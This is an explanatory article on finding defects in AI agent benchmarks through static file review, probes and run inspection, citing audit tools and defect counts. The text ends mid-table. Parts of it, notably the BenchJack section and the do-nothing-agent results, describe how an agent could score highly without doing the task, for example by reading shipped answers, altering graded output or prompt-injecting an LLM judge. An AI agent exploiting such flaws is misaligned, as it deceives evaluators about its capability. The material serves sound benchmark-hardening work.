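# Finding Defects in AI Agent Benchmarks: Static Code Review and Inspection of Agent Runs

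## The parts of an agent benchmark and the ways they can be wrong

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out with tools in a computer environment, plus a grader that marks each attempt as a success or failure. The agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step, it runs a command, edits a file or queries a database, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. Two widely used examples are SWE-bench Verified, which draws its tasks from bug reports in public Python projects, and Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release models, and companies use them to decide what to deploy.

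A multiple-choice test can go wrong mainly in its questions and answer key. An agent benchmark has more parts, most of them software, and a fault in any of them can make the score an inaccurate measure of what the agent can do. The two main ways to find such faults are to read the benchmark's files before anything runs and to read the records of what agents did in it.

### One task and its parts

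Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a coding task in which the agent has to fix a login system that accepts an empty password. A task like this is usually stored as a folder. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a layout with an instruction file, separate folders for the environment definition, the reference solution and the tests, and a configuration file that sets time and memory limits.

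The instruction is the text that tells the agent what to do. It appears near the top of the trajectory, the full record of one run, usually with other text around it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider can all add to what the agent reads, so reconstructing exactly what the agent read can take some work.

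The environment is the isolated computer that holds the login system's code, its database and the installed packages. The agent reaches it only through tools, such as a command shell, a file editor and a test runner. Evidence about both the environment and the tools therefore appears in the tool calls and their results. A "command not found" message may be the only sign that the task's author forgot to install a program. A tool result can also differ from the actual state of the environment. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tells a customer the flight is booked, when the outcome that matters is whether the database contains a reservation.

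The reference solution is the author's repair of the login system. It shows that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer. The agent should never see it, so it should not appear in the record of a run. If its text appears in a tool result, the environment has leaked it.

The grader in Anthropic's sketch runs two tests, one with an empty password and one with no password, and requires a rejection in both. It also looks for an event named "auth_blocked" in the security log, confirms that the agent called certain tools, and has a language model rate the code against a written rubric. The grading appears at the end of the trajectory if the harness saves it. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the grader's input, rubric and decision along with the submission, because grading is a frequent source of error.

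The harness is the software that starts the environment, runs the agent, records what happens and calls the grader. In the record of a run, it shows up in timeouts, crashes, step limits and the reason the run stopped. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tool definitions and control loops that turns a language model into an agent. It shows up in the system prompt and the pattern of calls and replies. A weak scaffold is normally a flaw in the agent, but as Kirgis and colleagues note, benchmarks often ship with their own scaffold, and a fault in that scaffold is a defect in the benchmark.

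*OmniStepBench* (2026) defines a task with a formula that has nearly the same parts: an instruction, an initial workspace, a set of tools, an "artifact contract", a scorer and a time budget. The contract lists the output files that the agent must produce, each with a validity check that returns 0 or 1, and multiplies the results. If one path in that list is wrong, the product is 0 for every agent, however good the rest of its work is.

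### Defect or agent error

A defect is a fault in the benchmark, rather than the agent, that can make a score misstate what the agent can do. When a run fails, an auditor has to decide whether the benchmark or the agent was at fault. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) give their auditing system, Auto Benchmark Audit, a test for this. The system judges whether a competent developer could reliably write a passing solution from the prompt alone. The task has a defect if the tests would reject most of the solutions that five such developers would write without seeing the tests.

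Under this rubric, the agent is at fault if it overlooks a stated requirement, writes buggy code, wastes time on a slow strategy, or does not know a standard technique. The task is at fault if necessary information is nowhere to be found, if two sensible readings exist and the tests accept only one, or if the tests depend on function names that are not in the prompt. A clear task gets a severity of 0 even if most developers would find it very hard, and so does a vague prompt if anyone in the field would know what to do. A gap in the task description scores 1 if it takes deliberate work to bridge and 2 if no expertise can bridge it.

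"Only the prompt" needs some qualification, because an agent can also explore its environment. The rubric counts the provided files as part of what the agent can know. Tu and colleagues distinguish details that an agent can discover while it works, such as file and column names, from choices that it cannot discover, such as a statistical method or a threshold. In one of their cases, a gene-expression task, the reference solution adjusts for the patients' sex. The instruction contains no hint of this, and a careful analyst who compares the two groups directly will get a different number.

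For a failed check to count against the agent, the expected behavior must be knowable and achievable, and the check must be able to tell that behavior from others. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working inside a simulated organization, adds that the situation must have been "posed", meaning that it actually arose in the run. If a simulated colleague never sends the message that the agent was supposed to answer, the failure is undeserved even if the task files have no defects. Reviewers can find this problem only by checking the record of the run.

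The developer test also cannot detect unearned success by itself, because a competent developer would pass a grader that accepts anything. Wang and colleagues cover this with a separate instruction to check whether the tests accept trivially wrong solutions.

### False passes and false fails

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) gives two requirements for a sound benchmark. Task validity requires that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity requires that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Each requirement can fail in either direction, and the direction determines whether the score is too high or too low.

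A false pass is a run credited with success although the agent did not do the task as intended. Suppose an agent working on the login system changes the code so that it rejects every password. Both password tests pass because they submit only bad passwords. If the grader has no test with a valid password, the run counts as a success even though nobody can log in.

A false fail is a run marked as failed although the agent did what the instruction asked. Suppose another agent repairs the hole properly and records each blocked attempt in the security log as "login_denied". The grader fails the run because it searches for "auth_blocked", a name that appears nowhere in the instruction or the code.

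Both examples are invented, and both could happen in the same task. Adding a test with a valid password would not make the log check fairer.

### The main classes of defect

Two published schemes sort defects by the part at fault. Auto Benchmark Audit has three categories: instruction, environment and evaluation. BenchGuard, the auditing system of Tu and colleagues, has four categories with 14 subclasses, and separates errors in the reference solution from errors in the grader. The table merges the two schemes and adds a row for faulty tools, because Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found that neither scheme has a category for them.

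| Part at fault | Category in Auto Benchmark Audit | Subclasses in BenchGuard | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | Essential information missing; contradiction within the instruction or with the reference solution or grader; task infeasible as written | A Terminal-Bench 2 task on installing Windows 3.11: the test needs a control socket at one exact path, which the instruction omits | Wang and colleagues |
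| Environment | Environment | Missing or conflicting packages; wrong paths; need for a network, an outside service or too much time | A Terminal-Bench 2 task on a video: the file had to come from a live YouTube address | Wang and colleagues |
| Reference solution | Evaluation | Wrong logic or method; wrong handling of data; output in the wrong format | A task in BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark: the solution treats a non-coding gene as protein-coding | Tu and colleagues |
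| Grader | Evaluation | Judge tied to one implementation; check that differs from the specification; valid output formats not covered; wrong tolerance; random variation ignored | A task in ScienceAgentBench, a data-analysis benchmark: the instruction calls for chemical structure codes, and the script searches for drug names | Tu and colleagues |
| Tool | None | None | A customer-service task in tau2-bench: a tool adds data to suspended phone lines, although its documentation limits it to active ones | Bellibatlu and colleagues |

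The boundaries between the rows are partly a matter of convention. In the Windows task, the test enforces a requirement that the instruction leaves out, and Wang and colleagues file this under instruction. Two programming tasks in the same benchmark fail agents for leaving extra files in a folder, a rule that the instruction also leaves out, but these are filed under evaluation. BenchGuard files a problem under the instruction when it could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, on the theory that authors forget to write down choices that seem obvious to them. Comparing how many "instruction defects" two audits found requires checking for rules like this first.

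An audit also needs rules for counting defects, because without them it can report the same fault several times. BenchGuard merges two findings if a single fix would remove both, and splits a finding in two if fixing one part could leave the other unfixed.

### Exposed, reached and verdict-changing

A defect in the files may not have affected any published score. Bellibatlu and colleagues, who tested benchmark tools against their documentation, distinguish three levels that also apply to other kinds of defect. A task is exposed if its score depends on the faulty part. A run reaches the defect if it triggers the fault. The defect is verdict-changing if it turns a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass.

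Suppose a harness copies the agent's changes into a fresh container for grading but leaves out any file the agent created. An auditor can tell from the code that every task graded this way could be affected. The fault occurs in a run only if the agent created a file, which the auditor can check by inspecting the run. It changes the verdict only if the tests needed that file, and finding that out requires grading the same work again with all the files in place.

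Rescoring a saved submission is enough when the fault took effect after the agent had stopped. If a tool or the environment was faulty, the agent might have acted differently after seeing correct results, so rescoring is not enough. Evaluators can either replay the recorded actions against the repaired version to see what score they would have received, or run the agent again.

### What each method reads, and how to measure its accuracy

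Static review means looking for defects by reading a benchmark's files without running anything. A person, a fixed rule or a language model can review the files, which include the instruction, environment definition, tool code, reference solution and grader. A probe is a scripted test that runs a tool, environment or grader without an agent. For example, an auditor might check that the reference solution passes or that submitting nothing fails. Trajectory inspection means reading recorded agent runs. The inspector usually has the files as well. For example, the trajectory mode of Auto Benchmark Audit supplies the task files, the recorded run and the test output. Comparing static review with trajectory inspection therefore usually means comparing files alone with files plus runs.

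Static review can establish exposure to a defect, but it can only predict whether agents will reach it. An auditor can prove that the defect is real by building a probe that reaches it, but this doesn't measure how often agents encounter it. Trajectories show how often they do, at least for the agents that were run.

Precision and recall measure how well any of these methods performs. Precision is the share of reported defects that are real, and recall is the share of real defects that the method reports. If a benchmark has 15 defective tasks and a reviewer flags 20 tasks, 12 of which are defective, precision is 12/20, or 60%, and recall is 12/15, or 80%.

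Nobody has a complete list of a benchmark's real defects, so researchers measure precision and recall against a known list, such as the repairs that the benchmark's maintainers made. A real defect missing from that list counts as a false alarm, so measured precision comes out too low. Measured recall can come out too high if the list holds mostly faults that are easy to find. For this reason, Tu and colleagues avoid the terms "precision" and "recall" for some of their results. Their list for ScienceAgentBench came from their own audit, and the benchmark's authors confirmed each entry. Tu and colleagues call the score on that list "known-issue recovery".

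### How 15 defective tasks distort two scores

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 10 fail correct work, 5 pass any submission, even an empty one, and 85 are sound. Agent A can actually do 80% of the tasks and agent B 40%. For simplicity, assume these percentages are the same for the sound tasks and for each kind of defective task.

Agent A passes 68 of the 85 sound tasks, none of the 10 that no agent can pass, and all 5 that every agent passes, so it scores 73 instead of 80. Agent B passes 34 of the sound tasks and the same 5, so it scores 39 instead of 40. The defects shrink the gap between the two agents from 40 points to 34. An agent with true success rate *p* scores 85*p* + 5 when it should score 100*p*, an error of 5 − 15*p* points. Agents with a success rate below one third therefore score too high and those above it score too low, with a perfect agent scoring 90.

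An agent that does nothing scores 5. Something similar happened in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks involve requests that the airline's rules forbid, and the grader counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

If each agent succeeds equally often on sound and defective tasks, the benchmark still ranks the agents in the right order. The order can be wrong when agents are good at different tasks. Suppose agent A can do 80 tasks, including all 15 defective ones. It scores 65 on the sound tasks and 5 on the defective ones, for a total of 70. Agent C can do only 75 tasks, all of them sound, but it scores 75 + 5 = 80 and ranks above A.

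Repairing only some of a benchmark's defects can make an agent's score less accurate. An auditor who reads only failed runs might find all 10 tasks that reject correct work and none of the 5 that accept everything. After the repair, agent A scores 81 and agent B scores 43. Agent A's score is now nearly right, but agent B's is further from the truth than before the audit.

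## Reviewing the task files and grading code before any agent runs

A static review needs only the benchmark's files, so an author can do it before release and a user can do it before paying for any runs. Most of what it finds is contradictions between files, such as the instruction, the reference solution and the grader, that can each look reasonable alone. Authors have trouble noticing these contradictions because the choices in their own solution seem obvious to them. Tu and colleagues call this tendency "solution fixation".

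### Collecting the files and comparing them in pairs

The reviewer first gathers the instruction, reference solution, grader and environment definition for every task. Terminal-Bench 2 keeps these in a folder per task, while SWE-bench packs each task into a data record. In Wang and colleagues' system, Auto Benchmark Audit, a language-model agent downloads the benchmark, reads the scoring code and writes a script that produces one record per task, with the instruction, the paths to the other files and a note on how scoring works. A second agent then audits each task in a fresh session. Its prompt requires it to open every listed file instead of guessing the contents from the name, and to report nothing if the evidence does not support a defect. The second agent can run shell commands, but in static mode it sees no agent runs.

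Tu and colleagues' BenchGuard puts all the text files for a task, with line numbers, into one prompt and sends it to a language model in a single call. It skips binary files, so it cannot catch a fault inside an image or a compiled program.

Four kinds of file make six pairs, and each pair raises its own question.

| Pair | What the reviewer checks | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and reference solution | Does the solution do what the instruction asks, and only that? | A BIXBench solution filters out some genes before computing a correlation; the instruction mentions no filter | Tu and colleagues |
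| Instruction and grader | Does the grader check everything the instruction asks, and nothing else? | A task in Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, asks for three researchers; the grader checks two | Wang and colleagues |
| Instruction and environment | Are the files and programs that the agent needs in place? | An invented case: the agent must inspect a project's version history, but the container lacks git | Wang and colleagues |
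| Reference solution and grader | Does the grader accept the reference answer and equally good ones? | A BIXBench grader appears to strip the minus sign from answers | Tu and colleagues |
| Reference solution and environment | Can the solution still run? | Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers repaired a solution that relied on an outdated package index | Wang and colleagues |
| Grader and environment | What does the grader need when it runs, and can the agent change it? | A Terminal-Bench 2 grader downloads test data from GitHub during grading | Wang and colleagues |

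Comparing files cannot expose an error that all of them share. One question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, shows Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* and asks what kind of building the artist made it for. The answer key gives "royal palace" in all three versions of the question. The artist painted the fresco for a convent in Florence, so the right answer is "religious institution". Auto Benchmark Audit flagged the key, but this required knowledge of art history as well as the files.

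### BenchGuard's six phases

BenchGuard's prompt takes the model through the comparisons in a fixed order:

1. Understand the task. The model works out what output the instruction requires and what kind of environment the agent will have.
2. Check the reference solution. It traces the code line by line and compares the input files, columns, method and output format with the instruction.
3. Check the grader. It looks for requirements that are not in the instruction, valid formats that the grader would reject, and tolerances that are too strict or too loose.
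4. Check the instruction. It looks for missing details that the agent could not discover while working.
5. Check the environment. It looks for wrong paths, missing packages and a need for network access.
6. Consolidate. It merges duplicates, splits compound findings and writes the report.

In phases 2 to 5 the model only takes notes, because one mistake often causes symptoms in several files. Simple scripted checks run alongside the model.

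The ScienceAgentBench authors later confirmed a defect in task 29. The instruction tells the agent to analyze a file named ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution reads bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. The grader compares the agent's output with the reference solution's output, so an agent that follows the instruction cannot produce the expected result. A reviewer could record this as three defects: wrong data in the solution, a contradiction in the instruction and a bad path in the environment. Under BenchGuard's "one-fix test" for merging findings, they are one defect, because correcting the file name in the instruction removes all three.

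Task 12 requires an ordered list of drugs, with one SMILES string per line. SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a row of letters and symbols, such as CCO for ethanol. But the grader searches the lines for drug names, such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instructions will fail, while one that writes names instead could pass. Neither the instruction file nor the grading file looks wrong by itself, and both had been through several rounds of human review.

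Tu and colleagues suggest either making the grader compare SMILES strings or changing the instruction to ask for names. Asking for names removes part of the task. Comparing SMILES strings keeps the task intact, but the grader must allow for one molecule having several valid strings.

The "split test" guards against the opposite error, where several defects are recorded as one finding. One BIXBench question did not specify how flexible a fitted curve should be, what "frequency ratio" meant, or which software to use. Fixing any one of these leaves the other two in place, so the question has three defects.

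These rules reduce double counting but don't eliminate it. Wang and colleagues calculated that BenchGuard, running on Claude Opus 4.6, made an average of 1.64 matching reports for each ScienceAgentBench defect it caught, while Auto Benchmark Audit made 1.40. The raw number of findings is therefore a poor measure of how many defects a benchmark has.

### Rating a finding and handing it to a person

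BenchGuard rates a defect's severity on four levels, based on its effect on grading. "Critical" means the task is impossible or fundamentally broken, "high" means the defect changes the verdict on valid solutions, "medium" means it affects some valid approaches, and "low" means it is a minor issue or an edge case. Auto Benchmark Audit rates severity as 0, 1 or 2, mostly by how much a competent developer would have to guess, although tests that accept wrong work also score 2. Neither scale measures how many agents a defect has affected.

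A finding is useful only if someone else can check it quickly. Auto Benchmark Audit records the claim, the files that support it, the likely effect on scores and a suggested fix. BenchGuard also requires line numbers and the relevant code, and it labels a finding a "warning" instead of a "bug" if the model cannot show that the problem harms the score. The model gives each finding a confidence value from 0 to 1. Values of 0.8 or more are for cases where a specific line contradicts a specific statement, and BenchGuard drops findings below 0.3. Tu and colleagues caution that these values are not calibrated, so there is no reason to expect that 80% of the findings rated 0.8 are real.

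The last step is for a person to review the reported defects. In one Toolathlon task, the agent must fill in sources for a list of AI models, and the instructions rank official websites above code repositories. Auto Benchmark Audit reported a major defect because, for one model, the answer key accepts only a copy of the code in a private user's account. The finding cites the file and lines and is persuasive, but the human reviewer disagreed with it. People also need to approve the repairs, because a new instruction or grader can change what the task measures.

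### How common the reported defects are

The largest static audit so far is by Wang and colleagues, who ran Auto Benchmark Audit with Claude Opus 4.7 on 168 benchmarks. They chose benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent model release reports and added others from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. They audited 34,285 tasks in total, using only a sample from each of the larger benchmarks. The system reported at least one major issue in 8,819 tasks, or 25.7%, and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

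| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major issue | Tasks with only minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medical | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Multimodal | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agentic and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
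| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Math | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |

Many of these benchmarks are sets of questions with no environment or tools, so 25.7% is not the rate for agent benchmarks. The rows for agentic and coding benchmarks give a closer estimate, but they still average over benchmarks with very different rates. The system reported major issues in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 5 of 89 in Terminal-Bench 2, 60 of 369 in OSWorld-Verified (which tests desktop computer use), and 44 of 108 in Toolathlon.

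The type of defect depends on how a benchmark grades. In math and science, where most graders compare an answer with a key, about two thirds of the issues were in the instructions. In safety and retrieval, where graders often rely on LLM judges and rubrics, more than half were in the evaluation. Environment defects were almost absent from math and science and more common in domains that need complex software.

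A benchmark can pass an audit and still have defects. Auto Benchmark Audit found no major issues in the 114 telecom tasks of tau2-bench, even though the benchmark contains the faulty phone-line tool that Bellibatlu and colleagues found. Auto Benchmark Audit has no category for faulty tools.

### How many of the reports are real

To measure the system's precision, reviewers manually checked 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks widely used by developers. They confirmed 73% under a strict standard and 91% when they included partly correct findings. For 30 minor findings, the figures were 63% and 83%. An appendix to the paper puts the number of major findings at 54, but 56 fits better because 41 of 56 is 73%, and no whole number out of 54 rounds to 73%.

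With a sample this small, the true strict precision could plausibly be from about 60% to 83%. Multiplying 25.7% by 73% would not give a valid corrected rate of defective tasks, because the reviewers sampled findings instead of tasks, a task can have several findings, and the 12 benchmarks do not represent all 168. The calculation would also leave out every defect that the audit missed.

Audits are inexpensive. Wang and colleagues sampled ten audits from each of six benchmarks and found an average cost of about $0.60 per task, ranging from $0.40 for MMMU-Pro to $0.80 for OSWorld-Verified. At those prices, auditing a 500-task benchmark costs $200 to $400, not including the cost of paying people to read the findings.

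### How many known defects BenchGuard finds

Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard with five language models on two benchmarks. One was ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 tasks and in which their own audit had found 12 author-confirmed defects. They scored each model by how many of those 12 it reported, so a high score mainly shows that a model can find defects the audit had already found.

BIXBench is a stricter test because its list of defects came from domain experts, who had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 separate defects, 21 of which were gaps or ambiguities in the instructions. A language model then judged whether each BenchGuard finding had the same root cause as one of the experts' revisions. The results below are from reviewing the files alone.

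| Auditing model | ScienceAgentBench: exact matches (of 12) | BIXBench: exact matches (of 24) | BIXBench: exact or partial (of 24) | BIXBench: total findings | BIXBench: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 11 | 23 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 9 | 14 | 43 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 12 | 21 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 66 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 8 | 14 | 58 | $3.64 |
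| All five pooled | 11 | 20 | 23 | 383 | $14.38 |

The best single model exactly matched 54.2% of the BIXBench defects, and pooling all findings from the five models raised this to 83.3%. Pooling helps because the models find different defects. GPT-5.4 was the only one to report that an LLM judge was tied to one way of solving a task, while the two Claude models reported the most problems with random variation. Counting only defects that at least three models report lowers the match rate to 45.8%, below that of the best single model.

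The 83.3% also depends somewhat on which model judges the matches. The five auditors matched 20 of the 24 defects with Gemini 3.0 Flash as the judge, 19 with GPT-5.4, and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tu and colleagues checked the 20 exact matches by hand and found no errors.

Auto Benchmark Audit did slightly better than BenchGuard on the same BIXBench list. Wang and colleagues ran it with Claude Opus 4.6 and matched 15 of the 24 defects exactly, compared with 13 for BenchGuard using the same model. On ScienceAgentBench, both matched 10 of 12. An auditor that can open files and follow leads may have a small advantage over a single model call, but a difference of two defects is weak evidence.

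Pooling gives people more to read, with 383 findings for 50 tasks. On the tasks that experts had revised, 272 findings, including duplicates, matched none of the revisions. Tu and colleagues reviewed these in less than an hour. In 112 of them, the model reported a problem with the grader without showing that it harmed the score. In others, it disputed defensible scientific choices or requested information that the harness already supplies. Only 24 findings pointed to a strong contradiction, and these concerned five tasks.

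Those five tasks include probable defects that the experts missed. In one, the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions, and all five models flagged this. In another, the question is about jackdaws but the expected answer appears to be for zebra finches.

The ScienceAgentBench team has since released a repaired version of its benchmark, starting from BenchGuard's findings. In the five comparisons that Tu and colleagues list, all with versions of Qwen3, four scores rose by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points and one fell by 1.9. Defects in the original benchmark had therefore lowered some scores and raised others.

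A smaller audit suggests that a much simpler setup can also find defects. The LessWrong forum post *every benchmark is broken* describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 the instruction, files, reference solution and tests for each task in Terminal-Bench 2 and asking it to rate the test coverage from 1 to 5. The benchmark's developers had already spent an average of three hours of human review on each task. The model gave 15 tasks a rating of 3 or lower. The author judged ten of these to be real problems and two to be false alarms, and lacked the expertise to assess the other three.

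In one of the real problems, the reference solution accepts some internet addresses that the instruction rules out, and no test covers them. One of the false alarms came from the model flagging a 90% pass mark that is stated in the instruction. The author discloses a fellowship at Fulcrum, which makes a tool for such audits.

### Manual checklists, component checks and fixed rules

People can also do a static review by hand. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (2025) for this purpose, drawing on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, and standard practice in software testing. Ten of its items concern task validity. The reviewer checks, for example, that nothing from one task carries over into the next, that the agent cannot access the answers, and that the environment does not depend on websites that change. One item, looking for odd results in pilot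 experiments, requires running agents.

Another 20 items concern outcome validity, and the type of grader determines which ones apply. If the grader looks for a phrase in the agent's answer, the reviewer checks that the grader can handle the word "not". If it compares the final state of a database, it should also check records that the agent had no reason to change. If it tests a program on random inputs, those inputs must be capable of revealing an error. For instance, the function relu returns zero for every negative number, so a function that always returns zero would pass a test that uses only negative numbers. The rest of the checklist covers how to report results.

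Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. The team then measured the effects. In KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, weak random tests inflated success rates by 31 percentage points. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points. These measurements are stronger evidence than a count of failed checklist items, but each required an experiment.

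*AgentSuite* (Suh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces component-based benchmark auditing (COBA), which combines fixed rules with review by a language model. It looks for mismatches among the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. Checking the tools is useful because a tool can report an action that it never performed, as Bellibatlu and colleagues found in the medical benchmark MedAgentBench. Suh, Ji and colleagues report that COBA's results closely match those of expert reviewers.

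A scanner that applies fixed rules is fast and gives the same result every time. It can search the grading code for functions that run text as program code, check an environment definition for unnecessary administrator rights, and trace where data from the agent enters the grader. However, it cannot judge whether a test measures what the instruction requires. A rule that searches for dangerous functions would not flag the SMILES grader, whose code is harmless but checks for the wrong thing.

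### Reviewing the files as an adversary would

The reviews described so far mostly check whether a task is fair to an honest agent. An adversarial review looks for ways an agent could get a high score without doing the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system built for this purpose. A coding agent maps how the benchmark produces its scores, especially where the grader handles something that the agent being tested controls. It then searches for eight classes of flaw, with help from rule-based scanners. Finally, it tries to prove that the flaws can be exploited by building a demonstration that scores well without solving the tasks.

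The researchers ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the number of benchmarks in which they identified each class as a major flaw. A benchmark can be counted under more than one class.

| Class | What is wrong | Benchmarks with this as a major flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect grading | 4 |
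| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs material from the agent as program code | 2 |
| Prompt injection of an LLM judge | The judge can mistake part of the agent's answer for instructions | 0 |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts text that only resembles the right answer | 1 |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | 1 |
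| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires | 0 |

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than some other classes of flaw but tended to affect every task, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how much of the score is at risk. Excessive permissions rarely broke a benchmark on their own, but they made other flaws more serious.

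BenchJack built a working demonstration for each of the ten benchmarks, and nine of the demonstrations achieved nearly perfect scores. This is strong evidence that the flaws they used are real, but it doesn't confirm the rest of the 219 flaws, many of which may be impossible to exploit on their own. BenchJack can also help repair the flaws it finds.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that this review must happen before any agent runs. A monitor that reads trajectories can detect cheating only after it has happened, when the score may already be public. Monitoring also adds overhead to every run, and the researchers cite several studies in which such detectors proved unreliable. To make early review practical, they offer a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the grading code runs outside the agent's container.

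The argument supports doing an adversarial review early, but not relying on it alone. BenchJack searches for ways to score too high, not for tasks that reject correct work. It isn't designed to catch an instruction that leaves out a statistical threshold, which is the main kind of defect on the experts' list for BIXBench.

### What the files cannot settle

BenchJack reads the grading code while it plans. An ordinary agent usually sees only the instruction and its environment, so it may never exploit a flaw that BenchJack can. For example, an answer file left in the container inflates a score only if an agent finds and uses it.

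Live services can also change after the review, and a reviewer who sees that a task depends on an outside database can't tell what it will return next month. One Terminal-Bench 2 task on proteins uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. The archive changed how it reports certain parts of a protein, and the reference solution stopped working. Slow or restricted access can also interfere with tasks. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that limits on the number of requests to WebArena's own websites kept agents from completing tasks.

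Static reviewers must also imagine the solutions that agents might try. Auto Benchmark Audit's model imagines its five developers, and it may not think of an approach that a real agent would take. Tu and colleagues give the example of a tolerance that turns out to be too strict only when someone scores a correct answer that lists its items in a different order. Partly for this reason, both systems generally find more defects when they can also read the work of real agents.

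Some faults show up only when the code runs. In a Terminal-Bench 2 task, the agent trains a text classifier with the fastText library, and the grader loads the result through a Python package for the same library. The maintainers discovered that the package cannot load some of the models that the library produces. The instruction and the grader look consistent to someone reading them, so finding the problem requires trying to load one of those models.

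## Testing the tools and the grader without an agent

Finding a fault like the fastText one requires running code, but not running an agent. Probes can test both the grader and the tools.

### Submissions with a known verdict

To test a grader, an auditor needs submissions that are known to be right or wrong. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, a study of automatically written graders, used four main kinds to check the graders of existing benchmarks:

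- The reference solution, which should pass.
- An empty submission, as if the agent had done nothing, which should fail.
- Near misses, such as the reference solution with one step removed or one value slightly changed, which should fail.
- Valid alternatives, such as the reference solution with a harmless extra lookup, which should pass.

The auditor should decide the correct verdict on a submission before running the grader, because a surprising result is easy to explain away afterwards. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark that uses professional engineering software, task authors label submissions according to the task's requirements, and a second person reviews the labels without relying on the grader's output. After repairs, the graders accepted all 96 sampled reference solutions and 85 alternative solutions, and rejected 21 empty deliveries.

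### Running the reference solution

If the reference solution fails, either the benchmark or the auditor's own setup may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. In 22 tasks the solution failed its own tests, in 10 it produced no verdict, and in one the environment would not build. They excluded these 33 tasks as "staging failures" and did not count them as defects. An auditor would have to find out why each one failed to tell whether the benchmark was at fault.

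When the reference solution passes, it shows that the solution and the grader agree, which *AGIBenchmark* (2026) describes as internal consistency, but they can agree on a wrong answer. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, points out that when the reference program also generates the expected answers, this test compares the program with itself. In one case, three models separately wrote programs that produced identical foreign-currency figures. These figures contradicted the reference, which used a scale factor that the specification never defined. The study suggests working out some expected answers by hand.

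The same study found 28 grader defects, including 24 that caused false fails and two that caused false passes. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

### Submitting nothing

The do-nothing agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks also passed 6% of its retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues trace this to tasks such as refusing to refund a non-refundable ticket, where the grader checks only that the database is unchanged. An agent that outputs all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because for some tasks the grader only searches the reply for a piece of text.

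The successor, tau2-bench, has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested 146 of its airline and banking tasks and found 23, all in the airline domain, where an agent gets full marks for doing nothing.

An empty submission can also expose faults in the code that reads test results. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) screened 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and excluded 45 for confirmed defects. In three SWE-bench tasks, the grader gave full credit to a report with no tests to count, so a submission with no changes could pass. In 35 Terminal-Bench tasks, the grader counted skipped tests as passes.

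### Near misses and valid alternatives

A grader that rejects an empty submission may still accept a near miss, meaning work that is almost right. On 33 of the 146 tau2-bench tasks, the grader rejected the empty submission but accepted at least one near miss. On average, it rejected only 53% of the near misses for these tasks. The table shows defects that Zhang and colleagues confirmed by running submissions through the official graders of six benchmarks.

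| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Defect | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline and banking | 146 | Full marks for doing nothing | 23 |
| tau2-bench, airline and banking | 146 | Rejects an empty submission but accepts a near miss | 33 |
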